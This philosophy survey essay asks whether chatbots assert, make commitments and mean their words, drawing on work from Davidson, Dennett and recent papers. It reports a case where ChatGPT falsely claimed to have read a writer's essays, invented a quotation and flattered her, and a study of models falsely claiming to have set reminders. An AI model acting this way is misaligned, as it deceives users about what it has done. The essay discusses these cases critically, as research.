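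*AI Assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn 2025) turns this view into a condition on asserting. It requires that a system's outputs have the function of describing how things are, which some models may acquire through fine-tuning, and that the people it deals with be able to sanction it. Williams and Bayne explain that a sanction in this sense requires listeners to keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker to be sensitive to their doing so, and a loss of credibility to be bad for the speaker. Users can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human ratings arguably makes it sensitive to their judgements. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for current chatbots.

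They illustrate the last condition with a thermometer that has a complaints button. After enough complaints, it cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to a loss of credibility, but it would be odd to say that anyone had punished it, or that it had been asserting the temperature. The example shows that responding to correction is not enough for assertion. But the thermometer also cannot explain a reading, defend it or tell a story about the weather, so the example doesn't show that the missing ingredient is interests. Williams and Bayne think that the more of these abilities a device has, the less obvious it is that it asserts nothing.

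Sanctions have a practical use, whatever one thinks of the thermometer example. Maggy has a reason to check the museum's opening hours because Ken will trust her less if she gets them wrong. Training can make a chatbot careful too, but if Ken complains about a wrong answer, his complaint may at best affect a later version of the model and won't make the chatbot more careful with the next person who asks.

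### Following norms and being responsible under them

Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, distinguishes two abilities that a speaker like Maggy exercises together. Norm-sensitivity is the ability to track the norms of conversation and adjust to them. Norm-responsibility is the ability to recognise oneself as bound by those norms and to own one's claims. Leighton thinks that models have a great deal of norm-sensitivity but no norm-responsibility. When a user points out that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney, a model apologises and uses the right city for the rest of the conversation, but it may repeat the mistake in a new one.

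That relapse could just be a failure of memory. A person with severe amnesia might also repeat a mistake he sincerely admitted an hour earlier. Leighton anticipates this and argues that giving a model stored notes would not be enough, because retrieving a sentence is different from treating it as one's own commitment. To own its reasoning, a model would have to identify earlier reasoning as its own, let that reasoning constrain what it says later, and take responsibility for resolving any conflict between the two. Researchers could test much of this, for example by showing an agent two incompatible reports that it wrote in different weeks and seeing whether it treats the conflict as its own to resolve. Leighton says both that the argument concerns only current systems and that better training will not close the gap. The behaviour of current systems is not enough to support the second claim.

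For Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, no test of that kind could settle the matter. Fenoglio describes talk between people and models as a new kind of language game with three features:

1. Only the person receiving the output enforces standards of correctness.
2. Only people are accountable for what happens.
3. An output counts for something in practice only if people take it up.

On this account, people keep score of what a model produces without the model keeping score of anyone. To have commitments is to hold a position in a practice of mutual assessment, where others can challenge you and make you bear the consequences. So no amount of good behaviour can show that a system holds this position, just as playing football well does not show that someone belongs to a team.

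The team analogy also shows a limit of the argument, because a club can sign a good player. If standing is something people confer, they might confer it on machines, and Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could do so. The first feature also looks less secure once models check people's work. A coding agent may run the tests and reject a programmer's claim that a bug is fixed. Fenoglio can reply that the rejection has force only because people have agreed to give it force, but the same is true of a newly appointed human referee's decisions.

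Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas to reach a similar conclusion. Habermas held that competent speakers implicitly claim that what they say is true, appropriate and sincere, and that others can challenge them on each count. Monti argues that chatbots cannot make these claims because they have no experience of the world, no social relationships as peers and no inner states to be sincere about. But people judge a speaker's sincerity partly by whether her actions match her words, and they can make the same comparison for an agent.

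### The argument from reciprocal respect

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, starts from what partners in a conversation owe each other. The argument relies on a notion of discursive respect, which is a disposition to give your partner's goal in the conversation proper weight when you decide what to say, and to act accordingly. In outline:

1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
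2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. Asserting requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that successful human assertions do.
5. Passing on knowledge in that way requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So present-day models cannot assert.

Premise 1 is fairly safe. It follows Grice's idea that people try to make their contributions suit the accepted purpose of a conversation, which they could hardly do while ignoring what their partner wants from it. Premises 4 and 5 depend on a narrow, technical sense of "assert", in which very young children do not assert either, although they can tell people things. Almotahari allows that people may learn from a model as they learn from a reliable clock. Anyone who uses "assert" more broadly could therefore accept the conclusion without conceding much.

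Most of the dispute is about premise 2. Almotahari argues that anyone who benefits from a partner's respect in a joint activity without returning it is freeloading. So if a chatbot had discursive respect for us, we would owe it the same. Ken owes Maggy an explanation if he walks off while she is in the middle of a sentence, but he owes a chatbot nothing if he closes the browser tab while it is still answering. Almotahari concludes that the chatbot never had any respect for Ken. Some people do feel that they ought to be polite to chatbots, and Almotahari compares this feeling to the discomfort of players who have to mistreat a virtual dog.

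The closed tab is weaker evidence than it looks. Almotahari suggests, as one possibility, that we owe discursive respect only to beings that can be harmed by not getting it, for instance by being made to feel small. If so, the reason Ken owes the chatbot nothing could be either that it gives his goals no weight or that it gives them weight but can't be hurt. Freeloading is unfair to somebody, so if a chatbot can't be treated unfairly, Ken owes it nothing however well it attends to what he wants.

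Almotahari answers that creating this obligation is part of what makes a disposition count as respect, so a disposition that did not create it would not be respect. This answer protects premise 2 but makes premise 5 harder to accept. If respect includes the power to put others under an obligation, it is no longer obvious that passing on knowledge requires respect. Close attention to what is true and to what the listener wants to know might be enough.

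He also argues for premise 2 more directly, on the grounds that models produce plausible falsehoods because their training rewards plausible text. This bears on whether they care about getting things right, but it is a weaker argument against models also trained to be accurate.

Almotahari extends the argument from asserting to meaning, using a comparison with chess from the philosopher Michael Dummett. To understand winning, a person must know that players aim to win, as well as how to sort final positions into wins and draws. Similarly, understanding what it is for a sentence to be true involves knowing how to let truth govern what one asserts. Almotahari thinks that doing this for a listener amounts to showing discursive respect. If models cannot show that respect, they do not understand what it is for an English sentence to be true, and it is hard to see how they could know what the sentence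 means.

One objection is that people can know how to do things that they can't currently do, like a violinist with an injured hand. Almotahari replies that the violinist would play again if her hand healed, while a model would have to gain something it has never had, which he suggests is a kind of vulnerability. But suppose engineers changed a model so that it could be hurt when a user closed the tab, and changed nothing else. Almotahari's reply would no longer apply to it, yet it is hard to see what the model would have learned about truth by becoming able to be hurt.

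Human bullshitters are also a problem for this step. They have no discursive respect for their listeners, but, as Almotahari himself says, they know how truth is supposed to govern assertion. He must therefore claim that a speaker who is incapable of respect can't have this knowledge, even though a speaker who merely lacks respect can. What people owe a model may bear on how they should treat it, but it is poor evidence about what the model's words can mean. Almotahari presents this last step as a doubt for enthusiasts to answer and does not claim to have proved it.

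### Whether somebody else can carry the commitment

One reply to all these arguments is that the commitment exists but belongs to a person. Leighton divides responsibility among developers, who choose how to train a model, deployers, who decide where to use it, and users, who decide when to rely on it. The philosopher Philip Nickel proposed a model for this in 2013, in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour and is responsible for what she says.

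The proposal works well when a person or organisation has endorsed the output. If Ken sends an email that a chatbot drafted, he asserts its contents. Williams and Bayne discuss a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines with the department's blanket approval. A driver who gets a wrong fine knows to hold the department responsible. But when Ken asks a general-purpose chatbot about the museum, nobody at the company has seen the answer or has any view about the opening hours. Ken cannot be asserting it either, since he asked the question.

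Butlin and Viebahn raise a further problem, as Williams and Bayne report it. Some proxies only read out a script, so the assertion belongs entirely to whoever they speak for. Others, such as spokespeople, have some freedom in what they say. A spokesperson makes her own assertions about what her employer thinks, and people can blame her if she misrepresents him. A chatbot composes its own sentences, so it is not much like a script-reader, but treating it as a spokesperson assumes the abilities that are in dispute.

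Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, adds that responsibility for a speech act is owed to a particular person, as Maggy owes her reasons to Ken. Löhr argues that treating chatbots as proxies leaves a gap in this responsibility, so either chatbots do not really speak or we need a broader notion of responsibility. Companies can close part of the gap by accepting liability in advance. Ken would then know who will compensate him for a wasted journey, though the company might still be unable to tell him why the chatbot gave that answer.

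### Partial assertion

Williams and Bayne think that the arguments on both sides are too strong to dismiss, and they propose that chatbots are proto-asserters. They compare chatbots to a toddler who says "zoo!" when asked what she did today. She seems to be doing something like asserting that she went to the zoo, but she only partly understands her words, has a limited grasp of other minds, and does not care about her credibility the way an adult would. Williams and Bayne see no sharp point at which such a child starts to assert. Chatbots also have some features of an asserter and lack others, though not the same ones as the toddler.

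This fits the mixed evidence better than a simple yes or no, and it explains why a chatbot seems closer to a speaker than a calculator does. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel object that speech acts do not come in degrees, since nobody half-promises or half-bets. Their objection confuses the ability to perform an act with the act itself. A child can gradually become able to make promises even if each promise is either binding or not. But a user who relies on a chatbot still needs to know whether a particular statement binds anyone, and he cannot learn that from the word "proto-asserter".

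### Commitments that outsiders can check

Engineers faced a version of this problem before language models existed. FIPA's definition of "inform" required the sender to believe what it said. The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that nobody outside an agent can verify whether it follows such a rule. He and other designers turned instead to public commitments. Anyone who can see the messages and later events can track these commitments, which are entries in a public record and require no particular state of mind.

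Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, apply this idea to language models. Drawing on Singh and later work, they write a commitment as:

c = ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩

A debtor x owes a creditor y an action α once a condition φ holds, within a time window δ, unless ρ releases the debtor. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that it will remind him at nine tomorrow to pay the rent. The chatbot is x, the user is y, α is the reminder, and φ holds once it is nine o'clock. If the user says he has already paid, that could serve as the release ρ. Otherwise, anybody can check shortly after nine whether the reminder came. A proposal that nobody has accepted creates no such debt, although agents sometimes act as if it did.

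A chatbot's promise can often be checked as soon as it is made. A chatbot that runs only when a user writes to it, and has no scheduling tool, cannot keep a promise to send a reminder at nine. Tang and colleagues call such a promise an empty commitment, and their checker looks for one by comparing the reply with the system's tools and settings. They gave 293 requests to four fairly small open-weight models. When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, they failed in 45.9% of replies. They made an empty commitment in 37.2% of replies and falsely claimed to have done something, such as setting a reminder, in another 8.7%.

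These figures are probably somewhat high for ordinary use. About half of the requests came from templates written for the study, and the failure rate on requests adapted from real voice commands was 26.2%. The checker also raised false alarms, but after removing these, Tang and colleagues still put the overall rate at 31.5% or more. The frontier model GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of replies, though it also judged the replies.

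Telling the small models what they could not do between messages cut their failure rate from 45.9% to 25.0%. It made no difference when they had a scheduler. The remaining failures in that setting included promising to send a reminder without calling the tool that sends it. Having the models rewrite the replies that the checker flagged worked better, reducing failures by 42.5 percentage points in the setting without tools. But the same checker also scored the results, so some of that improvement may come from wording that satisfies the checker.

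This supports Singh's point that outsiders can hold a system to what it says without settling what it believes or intends. Promises suit this method because observers can check whether the promised event happens. Checking the claim about the museum requires independent evidence of its opening hours, and checking whether the speaker was entitled to make the claim requires finding out where it came from. An agent can log its sources, so the entitlement part of Brandom's score can also be public.

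A public record of a commitment still does not make anyone fulfil it. Tang and colleagues count "A colleague will call you back" as empty if the chatbot has no way to pass on the request, because one agent cannot commit another just by saying so. For the same reason, a company takes on its chatbot's commitments only if it has agreed to honour them and the chatbot has a working way to tell somebody there what it has promised.

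## The view that a machine's words carry their ordinary meaning

Suppose a user asks Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, for the capital of Spain, and it answers "Madrid is the capital of Spain." Some philosophers hold that this sentence is true whether or not Claude intends anything by it or can be held responsible for it, because the sentence gets its meaning from English and not from whoever or whatever produces it.

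Stone and Stojnić give the fullest defence of this view. They ask only whether the sentence means that Madrid is the capital, and leave aside whether Claude itself means it. They call meaning "a low bar" because they think a system can produce meaningful sentences without a mind, intentions or rationality. They insist that calling a chatbot's output meaningful is not praise for the chatbot, and their main example is a conversation that went badly wrong.

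### The Guinzburg conversation

In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published screenshots of a conversation in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose which of her essays to include in a letter to a literary agent. When she asked how it would know which were strongest, it answered, "by reading them, the same way an editor or agent would". She sent a link to an essay, and it called the essay "a stunning piece", although it had not retrieved the text.

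Guinzburg became suspicious because ChatGPT never mentioned Madonna or Instagram, and asked whether it was reading the essays. It replied that it was reading "every word" and quoted a phrase about Instagram that she had never written. When she pointed this out, it promised her an honest answer. It then admitted that it had failed to open an essay on the website Substack, but falsely implied that it had read the ones on Medium.

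Stone and Stojnić argue that anyone who criticises these replies must treat them as meaningful, because replies without meaning could not be false. "I am actually reading them" is false only if it means that ChatGPT is reading something and "them" refers to Guinzburg's essays. The phrase about Instagram is a misquotation only if ChatGPT's words attribute it to her. Even the charge of flattery depends on knowing that "stunning" is praise.

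A sceptic can describe the conversation differently. Emily Bender and colleagues wrote in 2021 that readers of generated text are under an illusion of meaning. On that view, ChatGPT only produced text that readers would naturally take as a false claim. Stone and Stojnić find this way of talking cumbersome, and think that anyone who used it consistently would end up saying that people's words, too, have only the meaning that their audience gives them. The sceptic could still use "false" as shorthand for "false on the reading that everyone gives it". So the Guinzburg conversation makes it awkward to deny that chatbot output has meaning, but doesn't prove that it does. The dispute depends more on whether people's own words need an intention behind them to have meaning.

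### Saying something without intending it

Stone and Stojnić present the dispute as three claims that cannot all be true:

1. What chatbots write is meaningful.
2. Words are meaningful only if whoever produces them has suitable communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots have no such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give up the claim that chatbot output is meaningful. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever attribute intentions to chatbots, since they regard ChatGPT as a full linguistic and cognitive agent. Stone and Stojnić reject the claim that meaning requires intentions, which they argue is false of people too.

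Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but misspeaks and says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." She loses the point because she has said something false about rats. The word "rats" kept its usual meaning even though she never intended to use it.

In another of their examples, a doctor wants a patient, Mary, to have her medication at six. He looks at his watch, which stopped at four, an hour ago, points to Room 9 and tells the nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, so the nurse gives the medication to Jane at seven. The nurse can fairly say that those were the doctor's instructions, although the doctor had a different patient and a different time in mind.

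These examples show that a speaker's words can mean something she did not intend, but not that words can have meaning without any intention behind them. The contestant and the doctor were both trying to tell somebody something in English. An intentionalist could reply that meaning requires only a general intention to speak the language. To rule that out, Stone and Stojnić need to explain what makes something a word when its producer has no intentions.

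### How production and convention give words their meaning

Stone and Stojnić hold that whether something is a word depends on how it was produced, not just on its shape or sound. If a gust of wind happened to sound like "Spain", it would not have produced a word. They draw on a standard psycholinguistic model of speech, in which a speaker starts with a concept she wants to express. The concept activates an entry in her mental lexicon, or stored vocabulary, and the activation spreads to the entries for related words. The most active entry is selected and controls the later steps, from grammar to the movements of her mouth. Someone who wants to say "tennis racket" may say "tennis bat" because the entry for "bat" was the most active. Stone and Stojnić conclude that the word a speaker utters is the one she selects in this automatic process, whatever she intended.

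An entry's history determines which public word it corresponds to. English has two words spelled "racket". The sporting one goes back through French and Latin to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while the one for noise began in Middle English as an imitation of the sound. A speaker uses the sporting word if the entry she selects traces back to the Arabic word through the people she learned it from.

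This account also handles the case that Hattiangadi and Schoubye use to argue that intentions determine meaning. Sita mistook a sports bat for the animal and said that a bat was stuck in the window. She presumably selected the entry for the animal, so what she said was a false claim about an animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reach the same verdict, so the example doesn't favor either account.

Stone and Stojnić think that training gives a language model something similar to a lexicon. At first, the vectors for different occurrences of "racket" vary only at random. But occurrences near "tennis" help predict words like "serve", and occurrences near "awful" help predict words like "din". Training gradually pushes the two groups apart until the model has a distinct pattern for each of the two words, and these patterns influence what it writes. Since the model acquired the patterns from human text,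 its words have, on their view, the right kind of history to carry their ordinary meaning.

This part of the argument is empirical, and the studies that Stone and Stojnić cite for separate word senses examined BERT, an older model designed to analyse text rather than hold conversations. Chatbots probably have similar patterns, since they rarely confuse the two senses of "racket". A more serious difference is that human speech starts from something the speaker wants to express, while a model starts from the preceding text. A critic could say that the later steps in producing speech get their meaning from what the speaker wants to express. Stone and Stojnić can reply that a word said by a slip of the tongue keeps its meaning even though it doesn't match what the speaker wanted to express.

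When a system produces an English word, the conventions of English determine what the word means. The system does not have to be a party to those conventions in Lewis's sense, which would require it to have expectations and preferences about what others do. Stone and Stojnić compare such a system to a chess program, whose outputs count as chess moves even though the program does not intentionally follow the rules.

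Words like "she" and "that" are harder because their reference changes with the occasion, and many philosophers think the speaker's intention settles it. If so, chatbots would still say nothing definite in a great many of their sentences. Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of discourse settle the reference instead. Their example is the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People find it odd and hear "her" as a mistaken way of referring to Reagan. If they were simply looking for the most sensible intention, they would choose Thatcher, who fits the pronoun and has just been mentioned. A rule that matches the objects of the two clauses seems to prevent this. The example is good evidence about pronouns in parallel clauses, but Stone and Stojnić need such rules to cover context-dependent language in general.

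### Whether models inherit the reference of names

Philosophers have had a parallel debate about names. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, address the worry that a model trained on text has only ever received strings of symbols. They reply that these strings have histories. The student in their Peano example can refer to Peano by belonging to a community whose use of the name goes back to him. A model's use of "Peano" would also refer to him if the model belonged to that community. They think the question to ask is whether models do belong to it, and they do not claim to have settled it.

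Mandelkern and Linzen end with Izzy, a man who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and sends messages from his brainwaves. If he learned to converse and wrote about Peano, most people would accept that he was referring to Peano. The example makes it hard to argue that isolation from the world prevents reference. But Izzy is human, so readers naturally assume that he intends to use names as his correspondents do. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model could have this intention, even in the undemanding, implicit form that children have.

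Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that models have no mental states and tries to explain how their words could still carry their ordinary meaning. Kripke held that someone who learns a name must intend to keep to its existing use, a condition meant to exclude cases like calling a pet aardvark Napoleon. Koch argues that a model keeps to the existing use by design, because its developers built it to apply words as its training texts do.

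Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, agrees that the names models use refer, but calls Koch's strategy "needlessly controversial". He doubts that models use words exactly as people do, since a model trained on text cannot look at a beach ball and describe it as red. He also points out that Koch's argument covers names and words for kinds of things, but not words like "every" or "if".

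Green relies instead on what the philosopher J. L. Austin called a phatic act, which is uttering words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. Green could say the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that the first word is a noun and the second a verb. The sentence would still mean that the dog barks, and he could say something true without knowing what he was saying. If dust settled on the floor in the shape of the written sentence, it would contain no words, because grammar played no part in producing it. Models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words keep their usual meanings.

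Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, makes two objections. The first is that phatic acts require intentions after all. A competent speaker whose cough sounds like "go" has not uttered the word. The second is that grammar cannot connect a name to its bearer. If Koch makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and someone happens to have it, he has not referred to that person. The objection about names is more damaging, because Green could answer the first by saying that grammar played no part in producing the cough. He could also say that a made-up name isn't yet a word of any language, but then he would need a history of use to explain what makes "Peano" one. Stone and Stojnić avoid both problems because their account requires a history for each word, whether it is a name like "Peano" or a word like "every".

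New names have no such history. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss a case in which GPT-4 had to describe a real historical figure under a new name and wrote about a "Marion Starlight" whose life matches Robespierre's. As Stone and Stojnić report the argument, the name could refer to Robespierre only if GPT-4 intended it to. Stone and Stojnić disagree. They imagine a friend who writes the same description while thinking of Paul Barras, another figure of the French Revolution, whose life he has misremembered. In their view, the friend's text is still about Robespierre. This is less convincing than the quiz example, because one could just as well say the friend wrote about Barras and got the facts wrong.

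### Whether designers supply the meaning

Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, argues that a system's words refer because of the people who build it. He thinks that Koch misdescribes training. On his view, a model uses its training texts as data about which words follow which, much as someone could count how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy without caring about their arguments. It therefore doesn't pick up names from other speakers as people do. But its designers meant it to give true and relevant answers, and they largely succeeded. A thermostat can likewise display a truth, such as "The temperature is 70.3 F", without intending anything.

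Wheeler also describes a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account. When their bank sends an automatic message to "Samuel", the name refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank is thinking of either. The general intentions of the bank's staff and programmers are enough to determine which one it refers to.

Stone and Stojnić accept this kind of explanation for form letters and computer-written weather reports, where engineers decide which data each phrase will express. The bank's program takes the name from one customer's record. But no engineer decided what "those pieces" would refer to when ChatGPT wrote to Guinzburg. A general intention that the answers be true doesn't settle which person or thing each answer is about.

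Wheeler suggests that a model picks out the bearer of a name by a detailed description. This view faces the problem that led philosophers to appeal to the history of a name's use, which is that a description can fit the wrong person. The student's only description of Peano, for example, fits Gödel. A model's training text contains enough about Peano to avoid this mistake, but it may not contain enough about a local councillor.

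### What users can rely on

Klein, a *New York Times* columnist whom Stone and Stojnić quote, needed a camp for his children on two odd days. GPT-5 gave him almost a dozen options, all real, and he enrolled his children in one. He could do this without knowing whether GPT-5 meant anything by its answer, but he did need the answer to be accurate. Ordinary meaning gives the user a definite claim to check, but it does not guarantee accuracy, since the false replies Guinzburg received were just as meaningful.

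Stone and Stojnić imagine Guinzburg having the same conversation with two other bots. One is secretly a crowd of people, and the other is a simple program that stitches together passages from existing texts. They argue that critics should judge all three conversations alike, because the words have the same meaning and the same effect on her. If they are right, Guinzburg also cannot tell from the meaning of the words whether anyone meant them. That would matter if she wanted to know the thinking behind a reply, since the people in the crowd could tell her what they had in mind.

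Truth alone would not make the conversation good, either. Even if ChatGPT had read the essays and could admire them, Stone and Stojnić would still object to the extravagant flattery. ChatGPT also offered to write a paragraph for the letter, although Guinzburg had not asked for help with writing. Nothing in the offer was false, but Stone and Stojnić think such offers serve to keep people using the product.

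The ordinary meaning of a sentence can also leave unclear something a partner needs to know. Green gives the example "The metal is not warm enough", which could be about keeping a plate of food warm or about working iron. A person who said it would have one of these purposes in mind, and a colleague could ask which. Green doubts that models can settle the purpose as speakers do, because that would require goals and projects of their own, but he thinks it may often be enough for the human reader to settle it. That works when the reader only wants information and can tell from the situation which reading is useful. It is riskier when an agent writes "I'll clean up the folder", because the user's reading of the sentence doesn't determine whether the agent will tidy the files or delete them.

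## The view that being interpretable is enough

If an agent writes "I'll clean up the folder", a user can find out what it means by watching what happens to the files. Interpretationists go further and hold that having beliefs, intentions and a language consists entirely in behaving in ways that the best overall interpretation explains by attributing them to the agent. On this view, a model that behaved this way would really have intentions and mean things, and nothing discovered about its tokens or weights could show otherwise. The view comes mainly from the American philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, although Davidson added conditions that many models would fail.

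### Davidson's radical interpretation

In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Davidson asked how someone could come to understand a speaker without a dictionary or any language in common. Suppose Kurt speaks only German and his interpreter speaks none. When he says "Es regnet", she could work out what he believes if she knew what the words meant, and she could work out what they meant if she knew what he believed. She starts out knowing neither. Davidson's solution goes roughly like this:

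1. She finds out which sentences Kurt holds true. She can often tell that he accepts a sentence before she knows what it means.
2. She notes the circumstances. Kurt accepts "Es regnet" on Saturday at noon, when it is raining near him, and rejects it on Sunday, when it is dry.
3. She assumes that he is mostly consistent and mostly right about such things. This is the principle of charity, and it lets her hold his beliefs fixed while she works out his meanings.
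4. She forms a hypothesis: "Es regnet" is true when Kurt says it at time t if and only if it is raining near Kurt at t.
5. She tests it against sentences that share parts with this one, such as "Es regnet nicht". A limited set of rules about words has to give the right result for every sentence that Kurt could build from them.

Charity allows for Kurt to make mistakes. One dry day a sprinkler hits his window, and he accepts "Es regnet". The sentence may mean that water is hitting the window, or it may mean that it is raining, in which case Kurt has made a mistake. The interpreter takes him outside. If he sees the sprinkler and takes the sentence back while water is still hitting the window, the second hypothesis is better, because it explains both the mistake and the correction.

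An interpretation can get a sentence's truth conditions right and still get its meaning wrong. *Struktura, intence a automatismy řeči* (Koťátko, 2025), a Czech paper on Davidson and language models, recalls an objection that critics raised in the 1970s. "Es regnet" is also true if and only if it is raining and a certain novelist either did or did not write a certain book, but nobody would say that this is what the sentence means. Davidson answered that hypotheses about a speaker's words must fit with hypotheses about his beliefs and aims, so that everything he says and does makes sense together. If Kurt says "Es regnet" and picks up his umbrella, his belief that it is raining explains why he picks it up, and the clause about the novelist adds nothing to that explanation.

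### Dennett's intentional stance

Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its moves from the physics of its chips or from its program, but either would take far too long. It is quicker to assume that the computer wants to win and can see that her queen is undefended, and therefore to expect it to take the queen. Dennett called this strategy the intentional stance. It means treating a thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts is a believer, and that there is nothing more to being one.

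Lederman and Mahowald turn this into three tests for whether beliefs and desires explain a system's behaviour well. The explanation must be accurate, it must make predictions in many independently specifiable circumstances, and those predictions must be easy to derive. The claim that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground fails the second test, since only the fall itself indicates when the apple has that desire. An explanation that passes all three is that a woman buys coffee because she wants it. This predicts that she will stop after a few cups and start again the next day, whereas deriving the same prediction from atomic physics would take too long to be useful.

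They think an interpretationist could already make a case that language models have beliefs. If a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what Lu is like, it may answer that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. A full explanation of this answer would involve the training data and billions of weights. It is much easier to say that the model believes Lu is a French history professor and has general beliefs about such people.

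This comparison leaves out a rival explanation that is just as easy to use, that the model writes what people usually write about French history professors. The two explanations lead to different predictions when the facts are unusual. Suppose the user adds that Lu has lost her voice and gives all her lectures in sign language. If the model then leaves the microphone out of a list of what her lecture hall needs, without being reminded, the hypothesis about beliefs explains this better than the one about typical text.

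### Starting from what models evidently do

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, give the boldest argument for treating models as speakers. It runs roughly as follows:

1. ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. It also makes suggestions, gives arguments and corrects its mistakes.
2. These abilities bring others with them. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows about the topic, and anything that knows something believes it. Answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals.
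3. So ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent.

Cappelen and Dever present the first premise as a plain observation, like seeing that a dog expects its dinner. They think philosophers should start from this observation and doubt any theory of meaning or mind that cannot accommodate it. Most philosophers instead start from a theory and ask whether models satisfy it. Stone and Stojnić object that accommodating the observation in this way requires radical changes to the philosophy of language and mind, which might lose what existing theories get right about people.

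Cappelen and Dever say that behaviour is strong evidence of a mind. They do not claim that having a mind consists in behaving a certain way, so they are not committed to interpretationism. If Jones is standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, people reasonably conclude that he is the murderer, and the bare possibility of an innocent explanation should not change their minds. Cappelen and Dever regard the Chinese room and the octopus as bare possibilities of this kind. An interpretationist can accept their argument and make the stronger claim that once the pattern of behaviour is there, nothing more remains to be discovered about whether there is a mind.

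To defend the second premise, they imagine Adam, who agrees that Claude has answered his question about the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows the answer. They reply that teachers set tests because correct answers show knowledge. If Adam denies that Claude's correct answers show knowledge, he can't explain why its answers keep being right and has no reason to expect the next one to be right.

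The first premise needs more support than it gets. Cappelen and Dever argue that people are excellent at detecting minds, and would put the success rate well over 99%. Hardly anyone mistakes a refrigerator for a thinker, and they say that even ELIZA did not fool people for long. But people earned this record when only other people could hold a conversation. Developers train models to produce text like the text people write, so conversation is the sign most likely to mislead here. Cappelen and Dever consider the worry that people detect other people and infer minds from that. They answer that readers happily ascribe minds to very strange creatures in fiction, but this shows only that people are willing to ascribe minds widely, not that they do so accurately.

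### Libraries, librarians and new names

Lederman and Mahowald look for evidence that does not depend on anyone's impression of a conversation. They ask whether a model is more like a library, which passes on what people have written, or like a librarian, who has beliefs and intentions. They call the library view "bibliotechnism" and first defend it against the objection that models write sentences nobody has written before.

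Suppose a simple program replaces the names in a sentence with other names from its data, turning "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because the program copied the name from people who used it for Plato and kept the original sentence's structure. Lederman and Mahowald think that models do something similar on a larger scale. Models trained on intelligible text produce intelligible text, and models trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. A model could therefore produce new sentences and still be like a library without a librarian.

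New names, such as GPT-4's "Marion Starlight", are harder to explain. A stronger example is a model that draws a picture out of typed characters, names parts of it, and then uses those names to describe it. The parts did not exist until the model drew them, so nobody could have referred to them before.

Lederman and Mahowald look for a person whose intentions could give such names their reference, and find problems with each candidate:

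- The people who rated the model's answers in training are an unlikely source, since models without that training also write text that seems meaningful.
- Its builders may have wanted only to measure the probability of sentences, and it would be odd if identical output meant something when one team built the model and nothing when another did.
- The user who typed the request may not exist, because a random process could have produced the same prompt.
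- Readers could supply the reference, but readers can also learn from things that do not speak. If a frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" on nights before wet weather, people could use it as a forecast, and the frog still would not be speaking English.

If the model has intentions, there is no puzzle, since it could name a part of the picture as anyone else would. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that new names provide some evidence that models have intentions in the interpretationists' undemanding sense. They add that on many views spiders and fish have beliefs too. The evidence is fairly weak, because somebody who thinks that English gives a model's words their meaning could say that "Call the left tower Bim" names the left tower no matter who or what wrote it. That would need a theory of naming without intentions, but such a theory might be easier to accept than the claim that models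 have intentions.

### Davidson's own conditions

Davidson himself would not have accepted that fluent conversation is enough. In papers from the 1980s and 1990s, he argued that thought and language require triangulation between two creatures and a world they share. In his example, a child learns to say "table" when there is a table in front of her. The table is only one link in the chain of causes that leads to her saying the word, which also includes light and the stimulation of her eyes. Her teacher responds to the same table from a different position, and the two respond to each other's responses. Their chains of causes meet at the table, so the child's word is about the table and not something in her eyes. The teacher's reactions also give the child a way to get it wrong, and Davidson thought nobody could have beliefs without grasping that beliefs can be false.

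Davidson applied similar reasoning to Alan Turing's test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Turing's Test* (1990), he objected that the interrogator sees only words. The interrogator knows what they would mean if a person had typed them, but cannot see how they relate to anything in the machine's surroundings. To find out whether the machine means anything, the interrogator would have to observe how its words are connected with objects and events, as Kurt's interpreter did when she took him outside. Millière and Buckner report that models now reliably pass short controlled versions of the test, but if Davidson was right, passing does not settle whether the models mean anything by their words.

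Davidson also thought history mattered. He imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical copy of himself. The copy would move and talk as he did, and his friends would notice no difference. Davidson denied that it would have thoughts or mean anything, because it had never learned a word in the presence of the thing the word stands for. He therefore held that present behaviour people can interpret is not sufficient for thought or meaning.

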